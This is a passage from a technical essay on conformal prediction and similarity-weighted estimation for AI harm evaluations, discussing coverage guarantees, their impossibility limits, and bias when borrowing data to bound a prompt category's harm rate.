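Vovk (2012, *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*) and Lei and Wasserman proved that no useful method can meet it. If outcomes can be any real number, the interval must be infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α at almost every prompt that is not an atom (an atom is a prompt with positive probability). Vovk also showed that if outcomes are labels, each possible label must appear in the prediction set with probability at least 1 − α. With two harm labels, a 95% set must therefore contain at least 1.9 labels on average. On the judge's scale from 0 to 100, the average interval must be at least 95 points long.

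Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. It takes any prompt x and any grade, such as 100, and changes the population slightly so that one draw in a billion is x with a grade of 100. The prompt x is then an atom whose grade is always 100, so a valid rule must include 100 in the interval for x with probability at least 95%. But 420 draws from the changed population have less than one chance in two million of including the added prompt, and without it the data have the same distribution as before. The rule must therefore include 100 almost as often in the original population. We can make the added share as small as we like and repeat the argument for every other grade.

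The result applies to every population without atoms, including those where grades vary smoothly. No valid rule can do better than one that ignores the data and returns the whole scale 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

Atoms are an exception. Vovk points out that a rule can give short intervals for an atom using only the earlier results on that same prompt, once there are enough of them.

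### Coverage for every large group

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, studied a weaker requirement, that coverage be at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. With δ = 10%, coverage may fall below 1 − α for rare kinds of prompts, but not for any group that makes up a tenth or more of the population.

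An easy way to meet this requirement is to run split conformal prediction at the error level αδ instead of α. Suppose α = 5% and δ = 10%. Then at most 0.5% of all outcomes fall outside their intervals. Even if all of these errors occur in one group that makes up 10% of outcomes, they affect at most 5% of that group's outcomes.

The number of calibration prompts needed rises quickly as the groups get smaller. A finite threshold requires at least 1/(αδ) − 1 calibration prompts, and with that minimum number the threshold is the largest score. The last column below shows the shortest possible interval if outcomes are normally distributed around an average the analyst knows.

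| Smallest protected group | Marginal coverage needed | Minimum calibration prompts | Interval length in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 95% | 19 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 199 | 5.6 |
| 1% | 99.95% | 1,999 | 7.0 |
| 0.1% | 99.995% | 19,999 | 8.1 |

If the noise is normal, guaranteeing coverage within every group that makes up 1% of prompts makes intervals 78% longer. The increase is much larger if extreme grades are more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

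Barber and colleagues proved that no other method does essentially better. Write L(1 − t) for the shortest average length of an interval with marginal coverage 1 − t, constructed by someone who knows the distribution. Their Theorem 2 states that in any population without atoms, a valid rule has an expected length of at least

the minimum over c between 0 and 1 of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ)

The easy solution is the case c = 1. Rules with smaller c use even stricter intervals but occasionally return an empty set at random. For the normal noise in the table, the minimum is at c = 1, so the last column is also the lower limit.

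The proof uses the sample–resample construction. Each prompt on the imagined list has one fixed outcome, so the prompts with the most extreme outcomes count as a group. A rule that covers 95% of outcomes in every group with a 10% share must therefore cover 95% of the most extreme tenth. As in Barber's proof, the same must then hold in the original population.

Suppose every prompt has a harm rate of 10%. The rule must then include the label "harmful" in 95% of its prediction sets, whereas ordinary marginal coverage would require it in only half of them.

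Guaranteeing individual coverage of 95% for at least 90% of prompts is no easier than meeting the requirement of Barber and colleagues. If more than 10% of prompts had lower coverage, together they would form a group that violates that requirement. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the two requirements are essentially equivalent.

A similar calculation gives an upper bound on the harm rate of every large group at once. A group can't have more harmful responses than the whole population, so its harm rate is at most the overall rate divided by the group's share of the population. Suppose the 420 prompts in the running example are a random sample from one population, and phone-tracking requests make up 1/21 of it. Two failures in 420 give an upper bound of about 1.5% on the overall harm rate. Multiplying by 21 gives an upper bound of about 31% for any group that makes up at least 1/21 of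 the population, even one that the evaluators pick after seeing the results. For phone tracking alone, this bound is much looser than the 13.9% from the category's own 20 prompts, which produced no failures.

### Limiting the groups

Theorem 2 depends on the huge number of possible groups. Barber and colleagues therefore also considered rules that must work only for a chosen class of groups. They modified split conformal prediction as follows.

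1. Count the calibration prompts in each set, and drop the sets with too few to plausibly make up a share δ of the population.
2. For each remaining set, compute a threshold from the scores of its members, at a slightly stricter level than 1 − α.
3. For a new prompt, use the highest threshold among the sets that contain it.

The method is valid for any class of sets, but a set with too few calibration prompts can make the intervals useless for every prompt in it. With 1,999 calibration prompts and δ = 1%, the first step keeps any set that contains at least three of them, because a count that low could be due to chance. But at the 95% level, a set with fewer than 20 gets an infinite threshold. The first step needs about 4,700 calibration prompts to reliably remove all such sets.

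The amount of data the method needs to produce short intervals depends on the complexity of the class. Barber and colleagues measure this complexity with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can "shatter". A class of sets shatters a collection of points if, for every subset of those points, some set in the class contains the points in that subset and none of the others. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2, because an interval can contain neither, either or both of two points, but it can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one.

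A natural class for grouping similar prompts is the set of all balls, each containing the prompts within some distance of a centre. In d dimensions, balls have a VC dimension of d + 1. If an embedding represents each prompt by 1,024 numbers, the VC dimension is 1,025.

Barber and colleagues show that if the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, evaluators can do no better than the easy solution at level αδ. For 420 tests that threshold is 842, and the balls in this embedding reach it. The theorem assumes that prompts are spread continuously through the space. It also requires coverage to hold for all exchangeable data (data whose order carries no information), not just for independent draws. For independent draws, their proof needs a VC dimension far above n².

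The modified method gives nearly the best intervals of its form if the VC dimension is small compared with δn/log²(n). The theorem doesn't specify a constant, but if it is 1 and δ = 1%, the balls would require about 30 million calibration prompts. A list of 50 named categories would require about 60,000, because its VC dimension is at most 5 (shattering six points takes 64 sets).

### One named category

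Evaluators who name a category in advance avoid the impossibility result. The proof for individual prompts relies on an untested prompt having no earlier results of its own. As Lei and Wasserman point out, a set with positive probability provides repeated observations, so a category does have earlier results.

Mondrian conformal prediction calibrates each category separately. Evaluators compute the threshold for phone-tracking prompts, for example, from the scores of those prompts alone. Vovk proved that this gives coverage of at least 1 − α in every category, with no assumption about how grades vary within or between categories. The method requires that the categories do not overlap.

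A 95% interval now requires 19 calibration prompts from the category itself. If the category has a 1% share, evaluators must sample about 1,900 prompts at random to get 19 from it, which is about as many as they need for the guarantee that covers every 1% group. They save effort only if they can draw prompts directly from the category. They also get shorter intervals if the category's grades are easy to predict, because the threshold no longer depends on the largest score in the whole population.

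Evaluators can use the 400 similar prompts without assuming anything about similarity by training the predictor on them and then calibrating on the 20 phone-tracking prompts. If the two groups resemble each other, this improves the predictions and shortens the intervals; otherwise the intervals get longer but remain valid.

With 20 calibration prompts, the threshold is the largest of the 20 scores. Coverage averages at least 95.2% over repeated evaluations, but one small calibration set can give much lower coverage. Vovk's formula for this variation gives 95% confidence that at most 13.9% of future phone-tracking grades exceed their limits. This equals the harm-rate bound for 20 clean prompts because both calculations start from 20 successes in 20 trials. All 20 calibration grades lie within their limits, just as all 20 responses were harmless.

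Prediction sets for harm labels give even less information about the harm rate. After 20 clean prompts, separate calibration gives the set {0}, and after any failure it gives {0, 1}. If the category's harm rate is p, the set misses the next label with probability p(1 − p)²⁰, which never exceeds 1.8%, so the rule is valid at the 95% level even if the harm rate is 30%. At that rate, {0} would be wrong 30% of the time when it appears, but it would appear in fewer than one evaluation in a thousand. A team that reports {0} as a 95% prediction set therefore cannot conclude that the harm rate is below 5%.

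Dividing the data more finely makes the shortage worse. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, warn that a fine partition may give no useful intervals when the total sample is small or moderate. A simulation in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) divided 100 calibration points among eight cells at the 90% level. Calibrating each cell separately gave 47.8% of the cells the highest possible threshold, which excludes nothing. When the same data were used to calibrate four larger, overlapping groups, only 0.1% of the groups received that threshold.

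### Overlapping categories

A phone-tracking request can also be in Spanish and framed as fiction. To keep the intervals valid for each topic, language and framing through separate calibration, evaluators would need a cell for every combination. With 50 topics, 10 languages and 4 framings, there are 2,000 cells, which need at least 38,000 calibration prompts in total. The method of Barber and colleagues allows groups to overlap, but it uses the highest threshold among the groups a prompt belongs to, which can make the intervals much too long.

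In *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022) instead calculate a prompt's threshold by adding one term for each group the prompt belongs to. They choose the terms by quantile regression, which minimises a penalty called the pinball loss. At the 95% level, the penalty is 0.95 for each point by which a score exceeds its threshold and 0.05 for each point by which it falls below.

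Minimizing this penalty gives the right coverage in each group. Raising the term for Spanish prompts slightly increases the penalty by 0.05 per point for each Spanish prompt scoring below its threshold and reduces it by 0.95 per point for each one scoring above. At the minimum these changes cancel, so 5% of Spanish prompts score above their thresholds, apart from small discrepancies when scores equal the threshold exactly. The same holds for phone-tracking prompts and every other group in the regression.

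This balance holds in the calibration data, but new prompts can behave differently. Jung and colleagues bound the difference with a term that shrinks as the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that term takes 16 times as many prompts. *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* (2023) notes that such guarantees also need smoothness conditions on the distribution of scores. Labels that can only be 0 or 1 do not meet these conditions.

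Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, removed these conditions by including the new prompt in the regression. Its grade is unknown, so they try every possible value. For each one, they add the resulting score to the calibration data, refit the regression and keep the value if its score is no higher than the fitted threshold. The regression treats the new prompt exactly like the others, so coverage in each named group is at least 1 − α for any distribution and sample size. If scores vary continuously, coverage is also at most

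1 − α + (number of groups)/((n + 1) × share of the group)

This upper limit indicates how much wider than necessary the intervals might be. With 50 groups, the limit for a group with a 1% share is below 100% only if there are more than 100,000 calibration prompts. With fewer, the theory does not rule out 100% coverage, which could mean intervals that span the whole scale. The formula is pessimistic when the groups do not overlap, because the regression then splits into one calculation per group and gives the same result as calibrating each group separately. A randomised version of the method achieves coverage of exactly 1 − α in every group.

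Groups are only one application of this method. Gibbs and colleagues start from the fact that exact conditional coverage for each prompt is equivalent to

E[f(X) × (1{Y lies in C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0, for every function f

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. They require this balance only for a chosen class of functions. A constant f gives marginal coverage, and an f that equals 1 inside a category and 0 outside gives coverage for that category. If f is a similarity weight centred on phone-tracking requests, the method guarantees coverage in a population reweighted towards them. That population can include requests to track employees or teenagers, and overcoverage there can hide undercoverage in the named category.

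The class of functions can't be too flexible. If it has as many free parameters as data points, the regression fits every score perfectly and the method returns the whole range of outcomes. Gibbs and colleagues therefore add a penalty on complicated thresholds when the class is infinite. Coverage then deviates from 1 − α by an amount that depends on f, which they show how to estimate from the data.

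### Limits on uneven coverage

Lee and Ren allow coverage to vary between groups but limit how unevenly the errors can fall. For a weight function f, let m(f) be the share of outcomes outside their intervals in the population reweighted by f. The analyst chooses a set of weight functions and a way of drawing one at random, and the method ensures that

E[m(f)^k] ≤ α^k

For k = 1, this limits only the average error rate, so one group can fail completely if the other groups' error rates are low enough. Larger values of k penalise concentrated errors more heavily, and as k goes to infinity, every group must have an error rate of at most α. The share of weight functions with an error rate of ε or more is at most (α/ε)^k. For example, with α = 10% and k = 2, at most a quarter of the weight functions can have an error rate of 20% or more.

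Suppose the weight functions represent 50 categories, each equally likely to be drawn, with α = 5% and k = 2. The squared error rates then add up to at most 50 × 0.05², or 0.125, so no category can have an error rate above 35%. If phone tracking is the worst category, its guaranteed coverage is 65% rather than 95%.

For k = 2, the algorithm splits the calibration prompts into pairs and draws a weight function for each pair. Two independent prompts from a category both fall outside their intervals with probability m(f)², so the pairs give information about the square of the error rate. The algorithm chooses the lowest threshold for which the weighted share of pairs with two errors, plus a safety term, is at most α².

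This takes a lot of data for narrow categories. At α = 5%, α² is 1/400, so the safety term requires about 400 pairs that lie entirely within the category drawn for them. If each of the 50 categories makes up 2% of the population, only one pair in 2,500 does, so the evaluators would need about a million pairs to get a finite threshold. Broad similarity weights require far fewer, since more pairs count towards each weighted average.

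Lee and Ren explain that squared error rates for individual prompts are hard to control when each prompt has only one outcome. They cite an earlier method that controls them when the data contain several outcomes for the same input, such as those from repeated runs of a prompt.

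## Similarity-weighted quantiles: the algorithms and their guarantees

Split conformal prediction uses one threshold for all prompts. Similarity-weighted methods compute a separate threshold for each target prompt, giving most weight to the scores of prompts that resemble it. This is attractive for a narrow category with many tested neighbours. The three main versions use nearly the same arithmetic but have different guarantees.

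### The basic local quantile

Suppose again that a judge model grades each response from 0 to 100, and for simplicity, let the score be the grade itself. *Localized Conformal Prediction* (Guan, 2021) starts from the following method.

1. Choose a similarity weight H and a bandwidth h. A box kernel gives weight 1 to prompts within distance h of the target and 0 to all others. A Gaussian kernel gives weight exp(−distance²/2h²), which falls gradually.
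2. Give each calibration prompt its similarity weight, and give the target prompt a weight of 1. Divide all the weights by their total.
3. Treat the target's own score as infinite, since nobody has observed it yet.
4. Add up the weights from the lowest score upwards until they reach 1 − α. The score at that point is the threshold.

If the weights are equal, this is split conformal prediction. With unequal weights, a few distant prompts with high grades no longer raise the threshold much, but a few nearby ones can raise it a lot.

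The infinite score is a safeguard for when there is too little data. At the 95% level, the threshold is infinite if the target's own share of the weight is above 5%, that is, when the other weights add up to less than 19 times the target's weight. In one of Guan's simulations, with 1,000 calibration points on a line, the smallest bandwidth gave infinite intervals for 23% of the test points.

A large bandwidth has the opposite problem. In the running example, suppose the analyst gives weight 1 to each of the 20 phone-tracking prompts and weight ½ to each of the 400 similar prompts outside the category. With the target's weight of 1, the total is 221, of which the phone-tracking prompts make up only 9%. Up to 5% of the total weight, or about 11, can lie above the threshold. Subtracting 1 for the target leaves 10, so 10 of the 20 phone-tracking prompts could have grades above a threshold computed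 for their category.

### How the basic version loses marginal coverage

Guan gives an example where even average coverage over all prompts is far too low. In terms of prompts, suppose a standard request always gets a grade of 0. It has 20 variants, each one nineteenth as common as the request itself, with grades spread evenly between 0 and 100. Every variant is close to the standard request but not to the other variants.

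For a variant, about 95% of the nearby weight belongs to the standard request and 5% to earlier tests of the same variant. The local 95% quantile is therefore 0 or slightly higher, although half of the variant's grades are above 50. As the sample grows, coverage for the variants falls towards zero. The standard request makes up 19/39 of the population, so overall coverage falls to 49%. With 200 variants, overall coverage falls to 9%.

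The basic version can also have coverage above the stated level when the bandwidth is so small that many of the thresholds are infinite.

### Guan's recalibrated version

Guan restores marginal coverage by changing the quantile level. The following procedure determines whether a possible grade y belongs in the target's interval.

1. Add the target to the calibration prompts, as if its grade were y.
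2. For each of the n + 1 prompts, compute a local distribution of scores, with the weights centred on that prompt.
3. Find the lowest quantile level at which at least 95% of the prompts have scores no higher than their own local quantiles.
4. Keep y if the target's score is no higher than its own local quantile at that level.

The method treats the target like the other prompts, so the target is no more likely than they are to be among the 5% that may exceed their local quantiles. This gives 95% marginal coverage for every distribution and sample size. Guan also found a way to avoid checking every possible grade separately. Once the similarity weights are available, the calculation takes time proportional to n log n.

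In the example with 20 variants, recalibration raises the quantile level from 95% to about 99.5%. Overall coverage returns to 95%, but coverage is 100% for the standard request and 90% for the variants. The variants remain below 95% because the guarantee is only marginal.

Hore and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, describe the recalibrated version more simply. It replaces each score with the weighted share of nearby scores that are lower, then runs ordinary conformal prediction on these local ranks. This explains the marginal guarantee. They know of no distribution-free guarantee of its local coverage.

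Under further assumptions, Guan proves that coverage at each individual prompt approaches the stated level as the sample grows. The main assumption is that the distribution of scores at two prompts differs by at most a constant times the distance between them. There must also be enough data near every prompt, and the bandwidth must shrink slowly as the sample grows. The adjusted quantile level then returns to 95% in the limit, so the basic version works there too. Because the result assumes unlimited data, it gives no guarantee for 420 prompts. It also requires scores that vary continuously, which excludes yes-or-no harm labels.

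The choice of distance matters as much as the choice of bandwidth. Guan recommends a distance that gives more weight to the features along which the spread of scores changes, and estimates it on separate training data. In harm evaluations, differences in spelling or length would get little weight if they do not affect how the model responds. The marginal guarantee holds even if the distance is poorly chosen, but the thresholds may then adapt to the wrong features.

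### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) developed weighted conformal prediction in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. The method is for cases where the calibration and test populations have different mixes of prompts but the same distribution of scores for any given prompt, a condition known as covariate shift.

Let w(x) be the ratio of how common prompt x is in the test population to how common it is in the calibration population. For a target x, calibration prompt i gets the weight

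p_i = w(X_i) / (w(X_1) + … + w(X_n) + w(x))

and the target's own weight, w(x) divided by the same total, goes to an infinite score. The threshold is the weighted 1 − α quantile. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that coverage in the test population is then at least 1 − α, whatever the distribution of scores. The ratio only has to be correct up to a constant, because the constant cancels.

This works because, given a shuffled list of the n + 1 prompts and their scores that doesn't identify the target, each prompt's probability of being the target is proportional to its weight w. Without a shift, the weights are all equal. The target's score is therefore a random draw from the weighted list, so it is no higher than the list's weighted 95% quantile with probability at least 95%. Replacing the target's unknown score with infinity does not change whether the actual score exceeds the threshold.

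*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that this reasoning applies to many conformal methods, including the randomly localised one below. Each method specifies a distribution for the data given partial information about them, such as the shuffled list.

Suppose that phone-tracking requests make up 1/21 of an evaluation's population but half of the population of interest. A phone-tracking prompt should then get 20 times the weight of any other prompt. With 20 phone-tracking prompts and 400 others, the two groups have equal total weight. The usual formula for the effective sample size is

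(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which gives 800²/8,400, or about 76. The weighted quantile is thus about as precise as one from 76 equally weighted prompts. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on data about aircraft noise. At a stated level of 90%, ordinary intervals covered 82.2% of outcomes after a shift, and correctly weighted ones covered 90.8%.

### What the basic version covers

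The basic local quantile uses the weights that weighted conformal prediction would use if the test population were the original population reweighted by similarity to the target x. Guan proves that, with probability at least 1 − α, the threshold covers the score of a prompt drawn at random from this reweighted population. Hore and Barber call such a draw a "synthetic sample".

The basic threshold has a valid guarantee for the blurred target from the first section, but none for the chosen prompt. The chosen prompt is the centre of its neighbourhood, not a random draw from it, and its scores may differ from those of its neighbours. In the example, a random draw from the neighbourhood of a variant is usually the standard request, and the threshold covers that request's grade of 0.

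### The randomly localised version

Hore and Barber reverse the roles of the target and the random draw:

1. Draw a random point X̃ near the target, using the similarity weight as a probability distribution. With a box kernel, X̃ is equally likely to be anywhere within distance h of the target.
2. Give each calibration prompt a weight according to its similarity to X̃, and weight the target in the same way.
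3. Put the target's weight on an infinite score and take the weighted 1 − α quantile as the threshold.

This version differs from the basic one only in that the weights are centred on X̃. X̃ doesn't have to correspond to a possible prompt, so in an embedding space it can be a vector that no text would produce.

The random centre turns the task into one with a known covariate shift. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a prompt is the target given X̃ is proportional to the prompt's frequency in the population times its similarity to X̃. The target is therefore a random draw from the population reweighted by similarity to X̃, and the method uses exactly these weights. The result of Tibshirani and colleagues then guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α for every value of X̃, and so also on average over X̃.

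In the example with 20 variants, suppose the centre for a variant is equally likely to be that variant or the standard request, and the centre for the standard request is equally likely to be any of the 21 prompts. If the centre is the standard request, the variants together have 92% of the weight, because a variant is much more likely than the standard request to produce this centre. The threshold is then about 95. If the centre is a variant, that variant has 36% of the weight, compared with 5% in the basic version, and the threshold is about 86. Coverage for a variant averages 90% over its two possible centres, and overall coverage is 95%.

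The disadvantage of drawing the centre at random is that two runs on the same data give different intervals. In Hore and Barber's simulations, the width varied by about 20–25% of its average in the worst case. An evaluator who redraws the centre until the threshold looks low loses the guarantee, so a safety team would have to fix the random seed in advance.

Averaging over many random centres does not solve this problem. Hore and Barber compute a p-value for each possible outcome and average it over repeated draws. An average of valid p-values is valid only up to a factor of 2, so a 95% guarantee becomes a 90% guarantee. The averaged method also often gave far wider intervals than necessary, because it behaves much like the basic version with a different kernel. Hore and Barber leave open whether there is a better way to remove the randomness.

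### Coverage inside a category

The random centre also makes it possible to prove something about coverage in a chosen set of prompts B. Hore and Barber's Theorem 2 applies to every distribution and every set. For any distance ε, coverage among the prompts in B is at least

1 − α − [P(X̃ is more than ε from X) + P(X is in B and within 2ε of its edge)] / P(X is in B)

The first probability measures how often the random centre lands far from the target. With a box kernel, it is zero if ε equals the bandwidth. With a Gaussian kernel, the analyst has to choose ε large enough to keep this probability small. This gets harder in high dimensions, because the distance between the target and its centre is typically about √d bandwidths in d dimensions, or about 28 bandwidths in 768 dimensions.

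The second probability is the share of all prompts that lie in B but within 2ε of its edge. The distance is 2ε because the target and a calibration prompt can be on opposite sides of the centre, each up to ε away. With a box kernel, if the target is more than 2ε inside B, all the calibration prompts with positive weight are also in B. Closer to the edge, the method may use scores from outside B, which can be much lower.

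Dividing by the share of prompts in B makes the guarantee weaker for narrow categories. Suppose a Gaussian centre lands more than ε away for one prompt in 1,000. For a category that makes up 1/21 of the population, this alone reduces guaranteed coverage by 2.1 percentage points. For a category with a 0.1% share, it removes the guarantee, since the affected prompts might make up the whole category. The edge term works the same way. If 1% of all prompts lie in the edge strip, a category with half of the population loses 2 percentage points, and one with a 1/21 share loses 21.

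The theorem's guarantee for a category comes mainly from the category's own data, which limits how useful borrowing can be. If a category is more than 2h from every other prompt, the box kernel has no edge loss, but it takes no data from outside the category. If the category is close to its neighbours and borrows many of their scores, the loss can be large. Actual coverage may be much better than the guarantee if scores are similar on both sides of the border, but the theorem does not assume this.

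The guarantee is better for populations in which similar prompts become more common by similar factors. Let g(x) be the factor for prompt x, and suppose it changes by at most L per unit of distance. With a box kernel of bandwidth h, Hore and Barber's Theorem 3 implies that coverage falls by at most hL divided by the average of g. For example, if g lies between 1 and 2 and takes at least 100 bandwidths to change by 1, coverage falls by at most 1 percentage point in any number of dimensions. This bound does not apply to a named category, because its g jumps from 0 to 1 at the border.

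### The effect of dimension

Hore and Barber work out the loss for a category shaped like a ball of radius r, using a box kernel. If prompts are evenly spread through the ball, the loss is at most

1 − (1 − 2h/r)^d

where d is the number of dimensions. This is the share of the ball's volume within 2h of its surface. If the density of prompts varies, the bound is multiplied by the ratio of the highest density in the ball to the lowest.

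In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. The table shows the loss for a bandwidth of one hundredth of the radius. The last column gives the number of category prompts that evaluators would need for an average of 19 to fall within one bandwidth of a centre deep inside the ball.

| Dimensions | Loss of guaranteed coverage | Category prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | 1,900 |
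| 2 | 4 points | 190,000 |
| 10 | 18 points | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| 768 | The whole guarantee | 1.9 × 10¹⁵³⁷ |

Many text embeddings represent a prompt with 768 numbers. Keeping the loss to 5 points would then require a bandwidth of about 0.003% of the radius, at which practically no two prompts would be neighbours. With a larger bandwidth, prompts would have neighbours, but the loss would increase.

Hore and Barber describe the same conflict for growing samples. The number of neighbours is roughly proportional to n × h^d, so the bandwidth h must shrink slowly enough for this number to keep growing. This is possible when the number of dimensions d is fixed, and coverage in ever smaller balls then approaches 1 − α. It is unrealistic with a few hundred prompts and 768 dimensions.

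The ball example assumes that prompts fill the space evenly, but real prompts do not. If they lie close to a surface with only a few dimensions, the number of neighbours and the share near the edge depend on that surface, and the loss can be much smaller. Evaluators would have to estimate the share of the category near its edge from the embeddings. This requires no harm labels, so a large collection of unlabelled prompts would help.

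### Learned embeddings and SpeedCP

Another option is to reduce the number of dimensions before computing similarities. Liu, Jung and colleagues (2025) note in *SpeedCP* that distances between raw high-dimensional inputs do a poor job of separating similar inputs from dissimilar ones, so they map each input to a few numbers, such as principal components or topic proportions, and compute the similarity weights from those.

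SpeedCP builds on the method of Gibbs and colleagues, which fits a threshold function by quantile regression. It uses similarity weights to build that function, rather than taking a separate weighted quantile for each prompt. A penalty λ keeps the thresholds from changing too abruptly.

The original method is slow with this kind of function because its binary search for the upper end of an interval refits the whole regression at every step. Liu and colleagues found that, between change points, the fitted coefficients change linearly with the target's assumed score. Only the prompts whose scores lie exactly on the threshold function affect this change. Their algorithm can therefore follow the solution from one change point to the next without a full refit. The coefficients also follow a simple path as λ changes, so choosing λ takes little computation.

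Liu and colleagues report that their algorithm runs 40 times as fast as the method of Gibbs and colleagues and produces intervals that are 30% shorter. It selects the bandwidth and penalty on separate data, so the choice does not interfere with calibration.

With the learned map, coverage refers to the small set of numbers that the map assigns to each prompt, and prompts with the same numbers are indistinguishable. If a two-dimensional map places requests to track a former partner next to requests to track an employee, the thresholds could have good coverage at every position on the map but poor coverage for the requests about former partners. Reducing 768 dimensions to two gives each prompt many neighbours, but the map has to preserve the differences that affect harm.

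### Estimated weights

With a kernel, the analyst chooses the weights, but to match a real population, such as the prompts that users will send after deployment, the analyst must estimate them. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that weighted conformal prediction requires knowing the high-dimensional ratio w exactly or to a good approximation.

Tibshirani and colleagues estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from inputs drawn from the test population. If the classifier gives an input probability p of belonging to the test population, its estimated weight is p/(1 − p). This requires inputs from the test population, but not their outcomes. In the aircraft-noise data, weights estimated with logistic regression or random forests both gave 91.0% coverage at a stated level of 90%. The random forests sometimes returned a probability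 of exactly 1, which would make a weight infinite, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

The aircraft data had only five input variables, while a classifier for prompts would probably use an embedding. Covariate shift is a reasonable assumption for complete prompts if the model and its settings stay the same. It may fail for embeddings, because real users and evaluators can write prompts that have similar embeddings but produce different responses. Weights also can't compensate for a kind of prompt that is missing from the evaluation.

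Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that the error in the weighted threshold's coverage from a single calibration set of m prompts shrinks at the usual 1/√m rate if and only if the average of w² is finite, whether or not w has a maximum. Here w is scaled to average 1 in the calibration population.

In the example where phone tracking rises from 1/21 of the population to half, the average of w² is about 5.5. Dividing 420 by 5.5 gives an effective sample size of 76, as before. If the weights are unrelated to which scores exceed the threshold, the actual coverage of a 95% threshold has a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for 420 equally weighted prompts. For a box kernel, the average of w² is 1 divided by the share of prompts within the bandwidth. If that share is 1%, 420 prompts give an effective sample size of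 only about four.

If the average of w² is infinite, the error shrinks more slowly as the sample grows. Pournaderi derives the rate for weights with a certain type of heavy tail. In one such case, the error is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as many prompts instead of four.

Analysts usually estimate the weights from the same calibration prompts whose scores they then weight. Pournaderi proves that, for standard parametric models of the ratio, this is harmless in large samples and can even make the threshold more precise than using the true weights would. But a bootstrap measures the threshold's uncertainty correctly only if it re-estimates the weights in each resample.

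### Local quantiles of harm labels

With yes-or-no harm labels, the scores are only 0 and 1, so a local quantile can only be 0, 1 or infinity. The basic version returns 0 if

weighted share of failures + the target's own share of the weight ≤ α

It returns infinity if the target's own share is above α, and 1 otherwise. A threshold of 0 predicts a harmless response. A threshold of 1 or infinity allows either label and so gives no information.

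At the 95% level with equal weights, the method needs at least 19 clean neighbours to return 0. If one neighbour failed, it needs 39 in total, and if two failed, 59. The same counts apply to the randomly localised version with a box kernel, except that they refer to neighbours of the random centre.

The threshold can be 0 even when the harm rate in the category is high. In the example with weight 1 on each of the 20 phone-tracking prompts and ½ on each of the 400 others, suppose 9 of the 20 and 2 of the 400 fail. The failures have a total weight of 10, and the target adds 1. Together they make up 11/221 of the total weight, just under 5%, so the basic version still returns 0. It predicts a harmless response to the next phone-tracking request even though 45% of the tested ones produced harm.

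Guan's recalibrated version can do even worse here, because its guarantee concerns all prompts together. If failures make up at most 5% of the n + 1 prompts, counting the target as a failure, the lowest possible quantile level satisfies the coverage requirement, and the method returns 0 for every target with at least one clean neighbour. With 420 tests, this allows 20 failures. If 18 of them were among the 20 phone-tracking prompts and two were outside the category, the method would still predict a harmless response for phone tracking.

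Like the prediction set {0}, a threshold of 0 is not an upper bound on the harm rate, even when all neighbours have the same rate. After 19 clean neighbours, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on that rate is 14.6%.

### Local quantiles of severity grades

Severity grades give more informative thresholds. Suppose the randomly localised version returns a limit of 30 for a new phone-tracking request. The procedure that produced this limit covers at least 95% of new grades, averaged over repeated evaluations, prompts and random centres. A safety team can use the limit to judge how severe a typical bad response might be, which it cannot do with yes-or-no labels.

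The limit still does not bound a harm rate. If the team counts grades above 50 as harmful, a limit of 30 does not guarantee that at most 5% of responses are harmful, because coverage from a single calibration set can fall below 95%. With an effective sample size of 76, actual coverage of 92% would be unremarkable, even if the weights were exactly right. In a narrow category, the edge loss could reduce coverage further.

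A confidence bound has to account for this sampling error and apply to a stated population. To bound the rate of grades above 50, evaluators have to fix that cut-off before testing and estimate the weighted share of responses that exceed it.

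## Similarity-weighted harm rates: how a smoothness bound makes an interval valid

To estimate a category's harm rate with borrowed data, evaluators can take the weighted share of failures among all the tested prompts:

estimate = (w₁Y₁ + … + wₙYₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here Yᵢ is the harm label (0 or 1) for prompt i, and wᵢ is the prompt's similarity weight. Local quantiles use the same weights to bound the grade of the next response, but this estimate is of a rate, so evaluators can build a confidence interval around it.

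### Sampling noise and bias

The estimate can differ from the category's harm rate π(G) because of sampling noise and bias. Sampling noise arises because another set of prompts and responses could have produced a different number of failures. Bias arises because the estimate gives some weight to prompts from outside the category, which may have a different harm rate.

Let v be the share of the total weight on outside prompts, and let π(O) be their harm rate. Over repeated evaluations, the estimate averages (1 − v)π(G) + vπ(O), so

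bias = v × (π(O) − π(G))

In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) derive the corresponding term for kernel weights on language-model benchmarks. This term is zero if all the weight stays inside the group.

Testing more outside prompts reduces the noise but not the bias. Suppose the category has a harm rate of 10%, the outside prompts have a rate of 0.5%, and 20/21 of the weight is on the outside prompts. The estimate then settles near 1%, however many prompts the evaluators test. Underestimating the harm rate like this is dangerous for a safety claim, whereas if the category is safer than its neighbours, the bias only makes the upper bound higher than necessary.

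Importance weights, the frequency ratios used in weighted conformal prediction, do not justify borrowing data from prompts outside the category. If the target population is the category itself, the ratio is zero for every outside prompt because none belongs to that population. Correct importance weights therefore give the direct estimate from the category's own prompts, and any positive weight on an outside prompt can add bias.

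### Pooling the 420 prompts

In the running example, 2 of the 420 prompts failed, both outside the category. If every prompt has the same weight, the 95% upper bound on the pooled harm rate is about 1.5%.

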